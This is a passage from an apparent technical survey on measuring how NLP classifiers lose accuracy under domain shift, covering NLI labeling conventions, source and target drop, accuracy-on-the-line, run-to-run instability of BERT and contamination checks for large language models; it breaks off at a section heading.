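A classifier can also lose accuracy because the new dataset's creators used the labels differently. Williams and colleagues discuss the sentences "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". These contradict each other if they are about the same boat, but if they are about different boats, both can be true and the correct label is neutral.

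SNLI's instructions told workers that the sentences described a photograph, which encouraged them to assume that both were about the same scene. For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues wrote and piloted instructions to get similar agreement on more abstract texts. Individual workers' labels matched the final label 88.7% of the time in MultiNLI and 89.0% in SNLI. But agreement among workers on one dataset does not guarantee that another dataset uses the same boundaries between labels.

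Talman and Chatzikyriakidis believe that SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction, closer to the one in logic. In one pair, one sentence describes a young child running over fallen leaves, and the other describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT predicted contradiction, which would be reasonable in SNLI, but SICK's label is neutral, presumably because there could be two children. SICK isn't consistent about this, though, since it labels another pair, about a blond child and a dark-haired child going down a slide, as contradiction.

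Different labeling conventions can't explain all of BERT's errors on SICK. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give five randomly chosen errors by the classifier trained on SNLI. In two, BERT labeled a neutral pair a contradiction, as one would expect if SICK defines contradiction more narrowly than SNLI. In another two, it labeled a contradiction neutral. One of these pairs is "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", which contradict each other under any sensible convention. Five examples are too few to estimate how common each kind of error is.

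Human scores give a rough idea of how much the labels contribute to the drop in accuracy. For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues showed annotators instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then had them label examples from the new ones. Annotators introduced to MultiNLI this way averaged 84.1% on the mismatched set, SNLI and SICK. That is about eight points below the 92% that crowd workers scored on MultiNLI in the earlier study, while XLNet-large lost about twelve points. The two groups were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that ambiguous pairs and changed conventions could account for a considerable part of the model's drop.

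Researchers can remove this problem by merging neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailed". McCoy and colleagues did so for HANS because they often could not decide between the two. For example, if the actor was helped by the judge, "The actor helped the judge" might still be true, but most readers would assume it is false. BERT's very low scores on HANS therefore can't come from disagreement about the boundary between neutral and contradiction.

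## Separating a harder test from a failure to generalise

A classifier can lose accuracy in a new domain because what it learned doesn't carry over, or because the new domain is harder for any classifier. Tweets, for example, are short and give few clues, so even a classifier trained on tweets makes many mistakes on them. Researchers usually measure the loss by subtracting a classifier's accuracy in the new domain from its accuracy in the domain it was trained on, but this difference combines the two causes. Comparing the classifier's accuracy in the new domain with that of a classifier trained there helps to separate them.

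### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call these two comparisons source drop and target drop. Let a(S→T) be the accuracy of a classifier trained in a source domain S and tested in a target domain T. Then

source drop = a(S→S) − a(S→T)

target drop = a(T→T) − a(S→T).

Source drop compares one classifier's scores on two tests, and target drop compares two classifiers' scores on one test. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

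source drop − target drop = a(S→S) − a(T→T).

The two measures therefore differ by the gap between the two in-domain scores, which is an estimate of how much harder the new domain is.

Suppose a classifier scores 90% in the domain it was trained on and 75% in a new domain, a source drop of 15 points. If a second classifier, trained in the new domain, scores 80% there, the target drop is 5 points, and the other 10 come from the difficulty of the domain. If the second classifier scores 70% instead, the target drop is −5 points, because the first classifier beats it by 5 points despite the source drop of 15.

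Calderon and colleagues distinguish four scenarios by the signs of the two drops. The scores below are invented, apart from the two cases just described:

| Source drop | Target drop | Home, new domain, local classifier | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (15) | Positive (5) | 90, 75, 80 | The classifier transfers imperfectly, and the domain may also be harder |
| Positive (15) | Negative (−5) | 90, 75, 70 | The domain is harder, and the classifier does better there than a local one |
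| Negative (−2) | Positive (3) | 90, 92, 95 | The domain is easier, which hides imperfect transfer |
| Negative (−2) | Negative (−1) | 90, 92, 91 | Neither comparison shows a loss |

The two measures are useful for different purposes. A company that chose a classifier because it scored 90% in its original domain will get 75% in the new domain, whatever the cause of the drop. Target drop shows how much accuracy the company might gain by labelling its own texts and training on them. To choose between two classifiers for one domain, the company can compare their accuracy in that domain without using either measure.

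*WILDS* (2020), which introduced a collection of datasets for studying changes of domain, had already argued for target drop using photographs of wheat fields. Wheat heads are harder to pick out when they grow close together. If they are more crowded in North American fields, a model trained on European photographs might do worse on North American ones even if training on North American photographs would not have helped.

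No later paper seems to use or criticise the two measures by name, but some make the same comparison. *MSciNLI* (2024), an entailment dataset built from scientific papers, reports that RoBERTa scored a macro F1 of 76.02% on papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS when trained on such papers, and 74.61% when trained on papers about networks. The training sets were the same size, so the target drop is 1.4 points. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) found that recordings with wind noise were hard to classify even after training on them, but were useful as training data for other noisy recordings. At least in speech, then, how hard a domain is to classify is separate from how useful it is as training data for other domains.

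### Losses that source drop hides

*WILDS* gives a more detailed example, in which BERT was trained to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews of books, films and television, kitchen goods and electronics. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. A version trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on the same clothing test, so the target drop was 7.8 points, even though the source drop of only 0.2 points suggested almost perfect transfer.

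For pet supplies, the three scores were 75.4%, 76.8% and 78.8%, so accuracy rose in the new category but was still two points below the local classifier's. With about 1,000 test reviews per category, that gap could be due to chance, but the gap for clothing is too large for that. Some of the clothing gap may arise because the local classifier could learn how often clothing buyers give each star rating.

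Changes over time can have the same effect. A BERT model trained on Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013 scored 71.4% on its own training reviews and 76.0% on reviews from later years, which were evidently easier. A second model, trained on the later reviews, scored about three points higher than the first on reviews from 2018.

Source drop can also give a misleading ranking of training sources. In the earlier comparison of four sources by Harkare and colleagues, RoBERTa's scores for all sixteen combinations of source and target are available, so both drops can be averaged over the three new domains for each source:

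| Trained on | Average source drop | Average target drop |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| Amazon | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 19.0 | 13.7 |
| Tweets | −0.7 | 8.8 |

The classifier trained on tweets scored 6 to 11 points below the local classifier on every kind of review. It still appears to lose nothing when measured by source drop, because it scored only 85.6 on tweets.

### A study of 14,000 domain shifts

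Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for more than 14,000 domain shifts, using seven language tasks and a set of fine-tuned and prompted models. For each task, they needed labelled training data in several domains, because measuring the target drop requires a classifier trained on each domain.

RoBERTa-large's F1 fell by an average of 3.0 points in sentiment classification, 1.5 points between MultiNLI genres and 23.9 points in aspect-based sentiment analysis. In the last task, a model has to find the features of a product or service that a sentence comments on and decide whether each comment is favourable. Much of the difference is probably because these features vary between domains, since diners comment on waiters and portions while laptop buyers comment on batteries and keyboards. Words of general praise are useful in both domains, but they don't indicate which features to look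 for.

One number per task is enough here if a study tests each pair of domains in both directions. Moving from an easy domain to a hard one adds as much to the total source drop as the reverse move subtracts, so the differences in difficulty cancel out and the two averages are equal. In the table for the four sources, both columns average 10.8.

The measures can still differ greatly for a single shift. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. Their strongest evidence comes from entailment, where a straight-line relationship with the difference between the in-domain scores accounted for 83% of the variation in source drop (R² = 0.83). If difficulty and target drop varied independently, this would mean that differences in difficulty were about 2.2 times as widely spread as target drops.

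This fits the earlier MultiNLI results, where ESIM did better on unfamiliar fundraising letters than on familiar articles from Slate. However, a high R² helps explain only why some source drops are larger than others, not why the average is above zero, so it does not mean that classifiers transfer well. For Harkare and colleagues' twelve transfers, R² works out at 0.78, nearly as high as in the entailment study, yet all twelve target drops are positive and the largest is 23.4 points.

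The source drop and the difference in difficulty are also partly correlated by construction, because both are calculated from a(S→S). If a training run gives an unusually high or low a(S→S) by chance, both rise or fall together. When the true drops are as small as those between MultiNLI genres, this random variation could account for a noticeable part of the relationship.

### Do challenge sets exaggerate the problem?

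Calderon and colleagues argue that robustness research has relied too much on challenge sets and on source drop alone, and that this makes the problem look worse than it is. The average drops of 3.0 and 1.5 points are far smaller than the 33- and 44-point drops on the sentiment and entailment targets in BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues chose partly for their difficulty.

Other collections have a similar bias towards large drops. *WILDS* includes only datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy. *WILDS* also examined changes of year and product category in Amazon reviews, and of year and reviewer in Yelp reviews, but found mostly modest drops and left these tests out. Someone who looked only at the finished collection would overestimate how much accuracy a classifier usually loses when it moves from one set of reviews to another.

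The entailment average has the opposite bias, because all the MultiNLI genres share artifacts from the same crowd workers. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on MultiNLI, its target drop was 8.5 points, several times the average between genres. The 23.9-point drop in aspect-based sentiment analysis shows that drops can be severe even when nobody selects difficult examples.

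A more basic objection is that an average over ordinary text can hide rare failures. Suppose a classifier gets only 10% right on one kind of sentence, which makes up 2% of its inputs, and 95% right on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 93.3%, just 1.7 points below its accuracy on the rest. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of the errors. An online shop can tolerate a few misread reviews, but a moderation system that keeps failing on comments about one group of people may do real harm.

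In the toxicity test in *WILDS*, for example, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified comments on news articles as toxic or non-toxic with 92.2% accuracy. *WILDS* also reports accuracy separately for the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight demographic groups. In the worst of these categories, accuracy was only 56.0%. This 36-point gap is not a target drop, because nobody trained a classifier on that category alone, and toxic comments may be harder to recognise regardless of whom they mention. But a training method that gave more weight to the worst categories raised the worst-category accuracy to 70.0%, so at least 14 points of the gap were avoidable.

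Chance also makes the worst results look worse. In the Yelp test, the classifier's average accuracy was 71.5%, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56.0%. With only 25 reviews per person, the 10th percentile would have been 60.1% even if the classifier had been equally accurate for everyone. Chance therefore explains most of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile.

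*Depth F1* (2024) proposes a score that gives extra weight to test examples unlike the source data. One of the models it tested classified Yelp reviews using similar reviews of baby products, films and mobile phones. The model's score fell sharply as the weight on unfamiliar reviews increased. One of these unfamiliar reviews says of a concert venue that "there is culture in Las Vegas and it begins at the Smith Center". A reader can easily see that this is favourable, but it contains no word that would be praise in a phone review.

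Challenge sets also have a different purpose from a sample of ordinary text. BERT's failure on HANS, for example, shows that it largely ignored word order, even though this has almost no effect on its MultiNLI performance. Calderon and colleagues are right that such a score is a poor estimate of the average loss in a new domain. Estimating how much a failure on a challenge set adds to that loss also requires knowing how often the relevant kind of sentence occurs in the new domain.

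### Missing and misleading yardsticks

Target drop requires enough labelled data in the new domain to both train and test a classifier. For a fair comparison, the new domain's training set should be about as large as the source's. *WILDS* never uses this comparison for its official datasets because the source domains contain most of the available data. Contrast sets are usually far too small to train on, so human accuracy on the originals and edits is a better check on their difficulty.

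If some training data from the new domain is available, *WILDS* recommends substituting it for an equal amount of source data and testing the resulting classifier in the new domain. This shows whether one classifier can do well in both domains. The result may underestimate what training only on the new domain would achieve, because the classifier has to fit both domains at once.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes a method that uses even less data, giving a trained model a few examples from a challenge set and then testing it again. Some of the entailment sets it tried were no longer difficult after this slight exposure, while others remained hard. If the difficulty disappears, the problem was probably that the original training data lacked such examples. If it remains, the model may lack the ability, or the challenge set may have faults.

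A local classifier trained on too little data is a poor baseline because its low score makes the target drop too small or even negative, so the outside classifier looks better than it is. Some of the local classifiers in the Amazon category test had much less training data than the outside classifier, so the small gaps in many categories don't rule out real losses. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports something similar for methods that adjust models' expressed confidence to match their accuracy. Corrections learned in another domain beat local ones when there was little to learn from the local data.

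A classifier trained in the new domain can also set too high a baseline, because it learns that domain's annotation artifacts along with the task, and the artifacts raise its score on a test set that shares them. For example, BERT's target drop from MultiNLI to SNLI was 10 points, and some of that may come from the SNLI-trained model having learned that "sleeping" suggests a contradiction, or how SNLI's workers used the labels. A classifier that had learned entailment perfectly but had not learned these patterns could still have a positive target drop.

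A classifier trained on the same kind of data as the test may learn patterns peculiar to that data, especially when the test is built from templates or edits. BERT's score on HANS rises from about 55% to 100% after training on the HANS templates. That gives a target drop of about 45 points, but part of the rise may be memorisation. A classifier trained on edited reviews can also learn patterns peculiar to the edits. One way to check for this is to test the classifier on a third dataset for the same task. If it does well only in its own domain, its score there overstates how much of the task it has learned.

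### Dividing a drop without a second classifier

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider the case where there is enough labelled target data to test a classifier but not to train one. To find inputs that are common in both domains, they train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and give the most weight to inputs it can't confidently assign to either domain.

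Let E(S) and E(T) be the classifier's error rates in the source and target domains. Let C(S) be its error rate on the shared kind of input with labels from the source, and C(T) the same with labels from the target. The increase in errors then splits into three parts:

E(T) − E(S) = [C(S) − E(S)] + [C(T) − C(S)] + [E(T) − C(T)].

The first part is large if the target contains more of the inputs that the classifier already found hard in the source domain. The middle part is large if similar inputs have different correct labels in the two domains, for example when SNLI's workers would have labelled a pair a contradiction but its SICK label is neutral. The last part is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in its training data. If E(S), C(S), C(T) and E(T) are 10%, 14%, 17% and 25%, the 15-point increase in error from source to target splits into 4, 3 and 8 points.

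Each part suggests a different remedy. Giving more weight to the hard source examples may be enough for the first part, but a change in the labels calls for new labelled data, and unfamiliar inputs call for more examples of that kind. Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records and satellite images, not on text. It may work less well when a classifier moves between very different kinds of text, such as from film reviews to tweets, because few texts would be common in both and the estimates would depend heavily on those few.

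The method also can't fully replace a local classifier. Errors on unfamiliar inputs count towards the last part whether the classifier failed to generalise or the inputs would be hard for any classifier. Distinguishing these two causes requires training on such inputs or asking people to label them.

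## Predicting out-of-domain accuracy from other scores

Out-of-domain tests take work to assemble, so it would be useful to predict their results from in-distribution accuracy. For many image classifiers, in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-domain accuracy almost exactly. For text classifiers, it works fairly well in sentiment classification but poorly in entailment, where training runs of the same model can match in accuracy on MultiNLI but differ by 50 points on part of HANS, the word-overlap challenge set. Accuracy on one out-of-domain test doesn't reliably predict accuracy on another either.

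### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers of many types, varying their size, training time and amount of training data. They tested each one on images from its training source and on images from elsewhere, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and a newer collection made in the same way, the points lay almost perfectly on a straight line (R² = 0.997). Neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line. Nearly all the classifiers lost accuracy on the new images, by an amount that could be predicted from their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

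The line is straight only after a transformation, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues used the probit, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. They also proved that such a line arises in a simple case with two labels, where the examples of each label form a round cloud of points. If the new domain multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction, then for a linear classifier

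probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × probit(old accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy in its own domain would score 91.9% in the new one, a source drop of 5.8 points. A classifier with 84.1% would score 75.8%, a source drop of 8.3 points. The drops differ although both classifiers lie on the same line.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If someone picks the shift knowing how the classifiers behave, the relationship can fail. This matters for text because people wrote much of ANLI and DynaSent to fool existing models.

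Under some natural shifts, out-of-domain accuracy is also not linearly related to in-domain accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital.

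### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, it provides a baseline for judging training methods. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁),

where a₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test, a₂ its accuracy on the new test, and β(a₁) the accuracy on the new test that the line predicts from a₁.

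In their example, one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the new one, and a second scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the line predicts 70% on the new test for the first model and 84% for the second. The first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −8, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the new test. Effective robustness shows whether a training method did more than raise accuracy in general, so it doesn't show which model to use.

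A method can also increase effective robustness by making a model worse. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses moves the model above the line. If the 97.7% classifier from the earlier example guessed on half of its inputs, it would score 73.9% in its own domain and 71.0% in the new one. The line predicts only 67.3% in the new domain, so the classifier's effective robustness would be +3.7 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a₂ that the method causes. On one test made from video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

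The baseline also depends on the training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits a separate line for the models trained on each of two image collections. By the same reasoning, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDb should have a different baseline from one trained on Amazon reviews.

### A line for question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared the scores of over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with their scores on 15 other question sets. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend between the two regardless of architecture. Model size and two training methods designed to improve robustness made little difference to effective robustness, which is how far a model's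 out-of-domain score exceeds the score expected from its SQuAD result.

Models given only instructions or a few worked examples lay well above this trend. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model given worked examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other sets. Fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 lowered their effective robustness. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports a similar loss for image models. In-distribution accuracy is therefore a poor basis for comparing a fine-tuned classifier with a prompted one.

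The main trend is in the average over 15 question sets. An average can follow a line closely even if some individual sets do not.

### The three patterns in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues plotted each out-of-domain set in their BOSS suite separately. To get models with a wide range of in-distribution accuracies, they trained three sizes of the same pretrained model on different numbers of examples, varied how many parameters could change, and tested the models at many points during training. They found three main patterns.

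The most common pattern was a rising line, which they report for all the sentiment sets and most of the toxicity sets. The sentiment plots have two such lines, a shallow one, mostly from T5-small, that starts at about 60% accuracy on Amazon reviews, and a steeper one, from the larger models, that starts at about 85%. A forecast based only on small models could therefore underestimate the accuracy of larger ones.

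In question answering, out-of-domain scores rose slowly with the SQuAD score at first, then much faster once the SQuAD score passed a certain point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn patterns that hold only in the training source and learn more of the real task later.

In entailment, the plots were V-shaped, with accuracy on ANLI first falling and then recovering as accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Yuan and colleagues borrow an explanation from research on larger language models, in which the data contains a "distractor task" besides the true one. Here the distractor would be detecting word overlap or some other shortcut. A moderately good model is better at this than a weak one, so it makes more errors where the shortcut fails, while a strong model can ignore it.

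The evidence for the V is thin. The ANLI plot runs only from 28% to 38%, with guessing at 33.3%, and Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand before fitting the lines. Sampling error on ANLI's 3,200 examples is only about ±1.6 points, so scores near 28% would be truly worse than guessing. That could mean something misled the models, but it could also result from how people chose the examples. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the relation between accuracy on an ordinary test and accuracy on a set of photographs that one network had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on the set, while for more accurate models each extra point on the ordinary test came with at least eight more on the set. ANLI's writers also tried to fool particular models, and T5-3B's large lead over T5-large on ANLI, despite similar MultiNLI scores, fits the same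 pattern.

This kind of selection can't explain why ContractNLI, a set of ordinary contracts, also gave a V. A model can score about 46% on ContractNLI by giving the same label every time, so the early fall may occur when the model starts to vary its answers.

In one case, the higher a model's in-domain accuracy at recognising toxic comments, the lower its accuracy on AdvCivil, an out-of-domain set of comments that a program had altered to fool such models.

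### Why falling lines are easy to miss

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that an inverse relationship between in-distribution and out-of-domain accuracy is more common than the literature suggests. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks on the tumour images, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes raised accuracy on the hospitals used in training and lowered it on the new one. The trend disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. Those versions had similar in-distribution accuracies but very different out-of-domain ones.

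They found falling trends to some extent on four of five further datasets, and cite published results on three entailment tests that show the same pattern. They attribute this to features that help in one domain and mislead in the other. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) add in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

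Developers usually keep whichever version of a model scores best on in-distribution data. When out-of-domain accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, this rule discards the versions that would have done best in the new domain.

### One hundred runs of BERT

The same model trained repeatedly on the same data can give very different results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT.

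All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS the picture was different:

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS: hypothesis rearranges words of the premise, not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| of these, passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

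Someone who had trained BERT only once might have concluded either that it cannot tell "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", or that it usually can. Across training runs, BERT consistently failed on passives and achieved near-perfect accuracy on most kinds of entailed pairs.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that the one it reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models that supports this. The runs that handled word order relatively well and the runs that ignored it occupied separate regions of the space of possible weights.

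### Why some tests are unstable

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each and tested them on many entailment sets. Scores were stable on MultiNLI, SNLI and the hard part of SNLI. They varied most on HANS and on sets of artificial questions about numbers.

To find the cause, they split the variance between runs into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels example i correctly and 0 otherwise. For N examples,

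Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ),

where the second sum covers every pair of examples. The first part is large if answers to individual examples are erratic, and the second is large if many answers change together. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation between runs was 1.51 points, but it would have been only 0.10 if the answers had varied independently. On MultiNLI the two figures were 0.24 and 0.18.

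HANS examples from the same template are so similar that a run tends to get them all right or all wrong. Adding more examples from the same templates would not make the score more stable, but adding more varied examples might. *ConjNLI* (2020) reports a standard deviation of only 0.59 points over ten runs of RoBERTa on a more varied challenge set about words such as "and" and "or".

Small differences between runs can also come from the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of test error across runs was 0.80 points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of similar examples. For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

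### Does one out-of-domain test predict another?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's accuracy on one out-of-domain entailment test predicts its accuracy on others. They fine-tuned four sizes of the language model OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three of OLMo 2 (7 to 32 billion), each on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI, with three runs per setting. They removed the neutral examples to avoid differences in labelling conventions. The models answered "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise, so guessing scores 50%.

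Each model faced seven out-of-domain sets: whichever of MultiNLI and SNLI it had not trained on, plus WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The largest models had these average accuracies after training on 128 MultiNLI examples:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (in-distribution) | 89.0 | 87.4 |
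| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 |

The two models are close on MultiNLI, but OPT is far ahead on SciTail and far behind on PAWS, so a study that used only one of those two datasets would rank either model first, depending on which it used.

Comparing such averages does not settle the matter, because a model that is better at the task in general will tend to do better on every set. Boglioni and colleagues therefore measured accuracy repeatedly during training and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on each out-of-domain set d from in-distribution accuracy. At each checkpoint they took the residual,

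e(d) = actual accuracy on d − accuracy predicted by the curve,

which is much like effective robustness, with the model's own training history as the baseline. They then calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of sets. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one set, it tends to do better than expected on the other.

The correlations showed no consistent pattern. Scores on the same two sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI instead of MultiNLI made no systematic difference.

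Part of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT scored close to 50% on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS, and residuals around chance accuracy reveal little about what a model has learned. With only three runs per setting, some correlations may also have the wrong sign by chance, though the reversal between SciTail and PAWS does not depend on the correlations. The study covers one task, tiny training sets and no model above 32 billion parameters.

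Taori and colleagues found a similar lack of transfer for images. Effective robustness on newly collected photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial distortions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial examples.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

For cases where accuracy does follow a line, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes predicting it from how often pairs of models give the same answer. This requires texts from the new domain but no labels. The weakness of any such method is that models can agree on a wrong answer. Each of the 100 BERT runs wrongly answered "entailment" on at least 96% of the passive sentence pairs in HANS, so any two runs must have agreed on at least 92% of them.

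### How many test sets and training runs

The number of runs a study needs depends on how much the test varies. On the HANS category with rearranged words, the standard deviation between BERT runs was 12 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same model will differ by about 14 points on average, so a new training method that gains 14 points in a single run may have achieved nothing. For averages over k runs of each method, the 95% margin on the difference is about

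1.96 × 12 × √(2/k).

The margin is 10.5 points with ten runs of each method, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 44 runs of each. On MultiNLI, where the standard deviation is 0.24, one run of each gives a margin of 0.7 points.

Averages are useful for comparing methods, but a company deploys a single run and has to test that one, since another could behave differently. Choosing among runs by their MultiNLI score won't help much. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on MultiNLI and SNLI had correlations above 0.95 with each other during training, but low correlations with scores on most challenge sets. Choosing the version of BERT that did best on part of HANS instead raised the average score on the rest from 61.6% to 64.3%, though the variation between runs hardly changed. Using HANS to choose a model also means that it no longer tests that model on unfamiliar data.

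There is no comparable formula for test sets. Boglioni and colleagues recommend using several, and their results don't show how to pick one that can represent the others. Supporting a claim that a classifier works on tweets requires a test on tweets, while supporting a claim that it generalises broadly requires tests that differ in source, how people made them and the kind of inference they involve.

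## Testing present-day classifiers and large language models

Researchers can call a test out-of-domain only if they know what data the classifier learned from. Large language models learn from vast collections of text that their developers rarely disclose, and these may contain reviews, tweets and even the test sets. This makes it harder to interpret such a model's out-of-domain score and to tell whether its training data included the answers. Some older tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate good classifiers from mediocre ones.

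### What "out-of-domain" can mean

For a pretrained model, the term can have at least three meanings:

- The model has never seen the test items, although it may have read thousands of similar texts.
- The labelled examples for the task come from another domain. For example, a model fine-tuned on product reviews labels tweets, even though its pretraining text included tweets.
- The test text is newer than everything the model learned from.

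Studies of fine-tuned classifiers generally consider only where the labelled examples come from. Calderon and colleagues extend this to prompted models by treating the source of the four labelled examples in the prompt as the training domain. If those examples are book reviews, a test on other book reviews is in-domain and a test on airline reviews is out-of-domain. But replacing four examples in a prompt changes a model far less than replacing thousands of training examples. A small drop in performance out of domain therefore shows that the model depends little on the examples, but does not show whether it could handle text unlike its pretraining data.

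Yuan and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of their BOSS datasets are out-of-domain for large language models. They count only text published after a model's training data as a confirmed shift. The model can't have memorised such text unless it repeats older material, but the text may still closely resemble the training data. A film review from this year, for example, probably reads much like one from five years ago. Once developers train a new model on more recent text, memorisation also becomes possible again.

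Some studies don't check whether their test data are out-of-distribution. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested three models on product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and on a set of medical diagnoses, and state that they assume both are. The assumption is doubtful for Flipkart, since these models were probably trained on many product reviews.

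### Checking for contamination

A test is contaminated if some of its items were in the model's training data. *Poodle* (2025) reports that a large language model labelled 93.7% of 5,000 IMDb reviews correctly, and notes that the model might have been trained on IMDb. Setting aside a random half of the reviews for testing does not prevent contamination, because the whole dataset has been public since 2011.

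The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, could do this because they had pretrained two models themselves, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each test example, they calculated the share of its tokens that belonged to a run of eight tokens also found in the training data. Examples above a chosen threshold counted as contaminated. They then calculated the estimated performance gain,

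EPG = accuracy on the whole test − accuracy on the uncontaminated examples.

If a share q of the examples is contaminated, and the model's accuracy is a₁ on those and a₀ on the rest, contamination raises the overall score by an estimated q(a₁ − a₀). For example, if 40% of the examples are contaminated and the accuracies are 90% and 80%, the estimate is 4 points.

The estimated gain from contamination was close to zero on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and αNLI, a test in which the model picks the more plausible explanation for two observations. HANS had almost no overlap with the training data, while SNLI and MultiNLI had a lot, probably because their premises come from public texts. A premise alone doesn't determine the label of the hypothesis a crowd worker wrote for it. Nearly every example in ANLI overlapped with the training data to some extent. The estimated gain on ANLI was large at the strictest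 threshold, but Madaan and colleagues attributed this to noise because so few uncontaminated examples remained for comparison.

This is reassuring about the two models they trained, but other developers use different data. The method also misses paraphrases and translations, and it can't match a hypothesis by itself if the hypothesis has fewer than eight tokens, which matters for datasets with short hypotheses, such as SNLI. Contaminated examples may also be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to contamination, which could hide a real gain or create a false one.

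When a model's training data is undisclosed, it is harder to check whether the model has already seen the test examples. Gupta and colleagues chose Mistral-7B for their tests with worked examples partly because the information released with it suggested that its instruction training had not included the standard language datasets, though the web pages used for pretraining may still have contained copies. Newly written contrast sets offer some protection, since a model that has only memorized the original example will tend to repeat its label, which is wrong for the edited version.

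### Test pairs that fine-tuned models have solved

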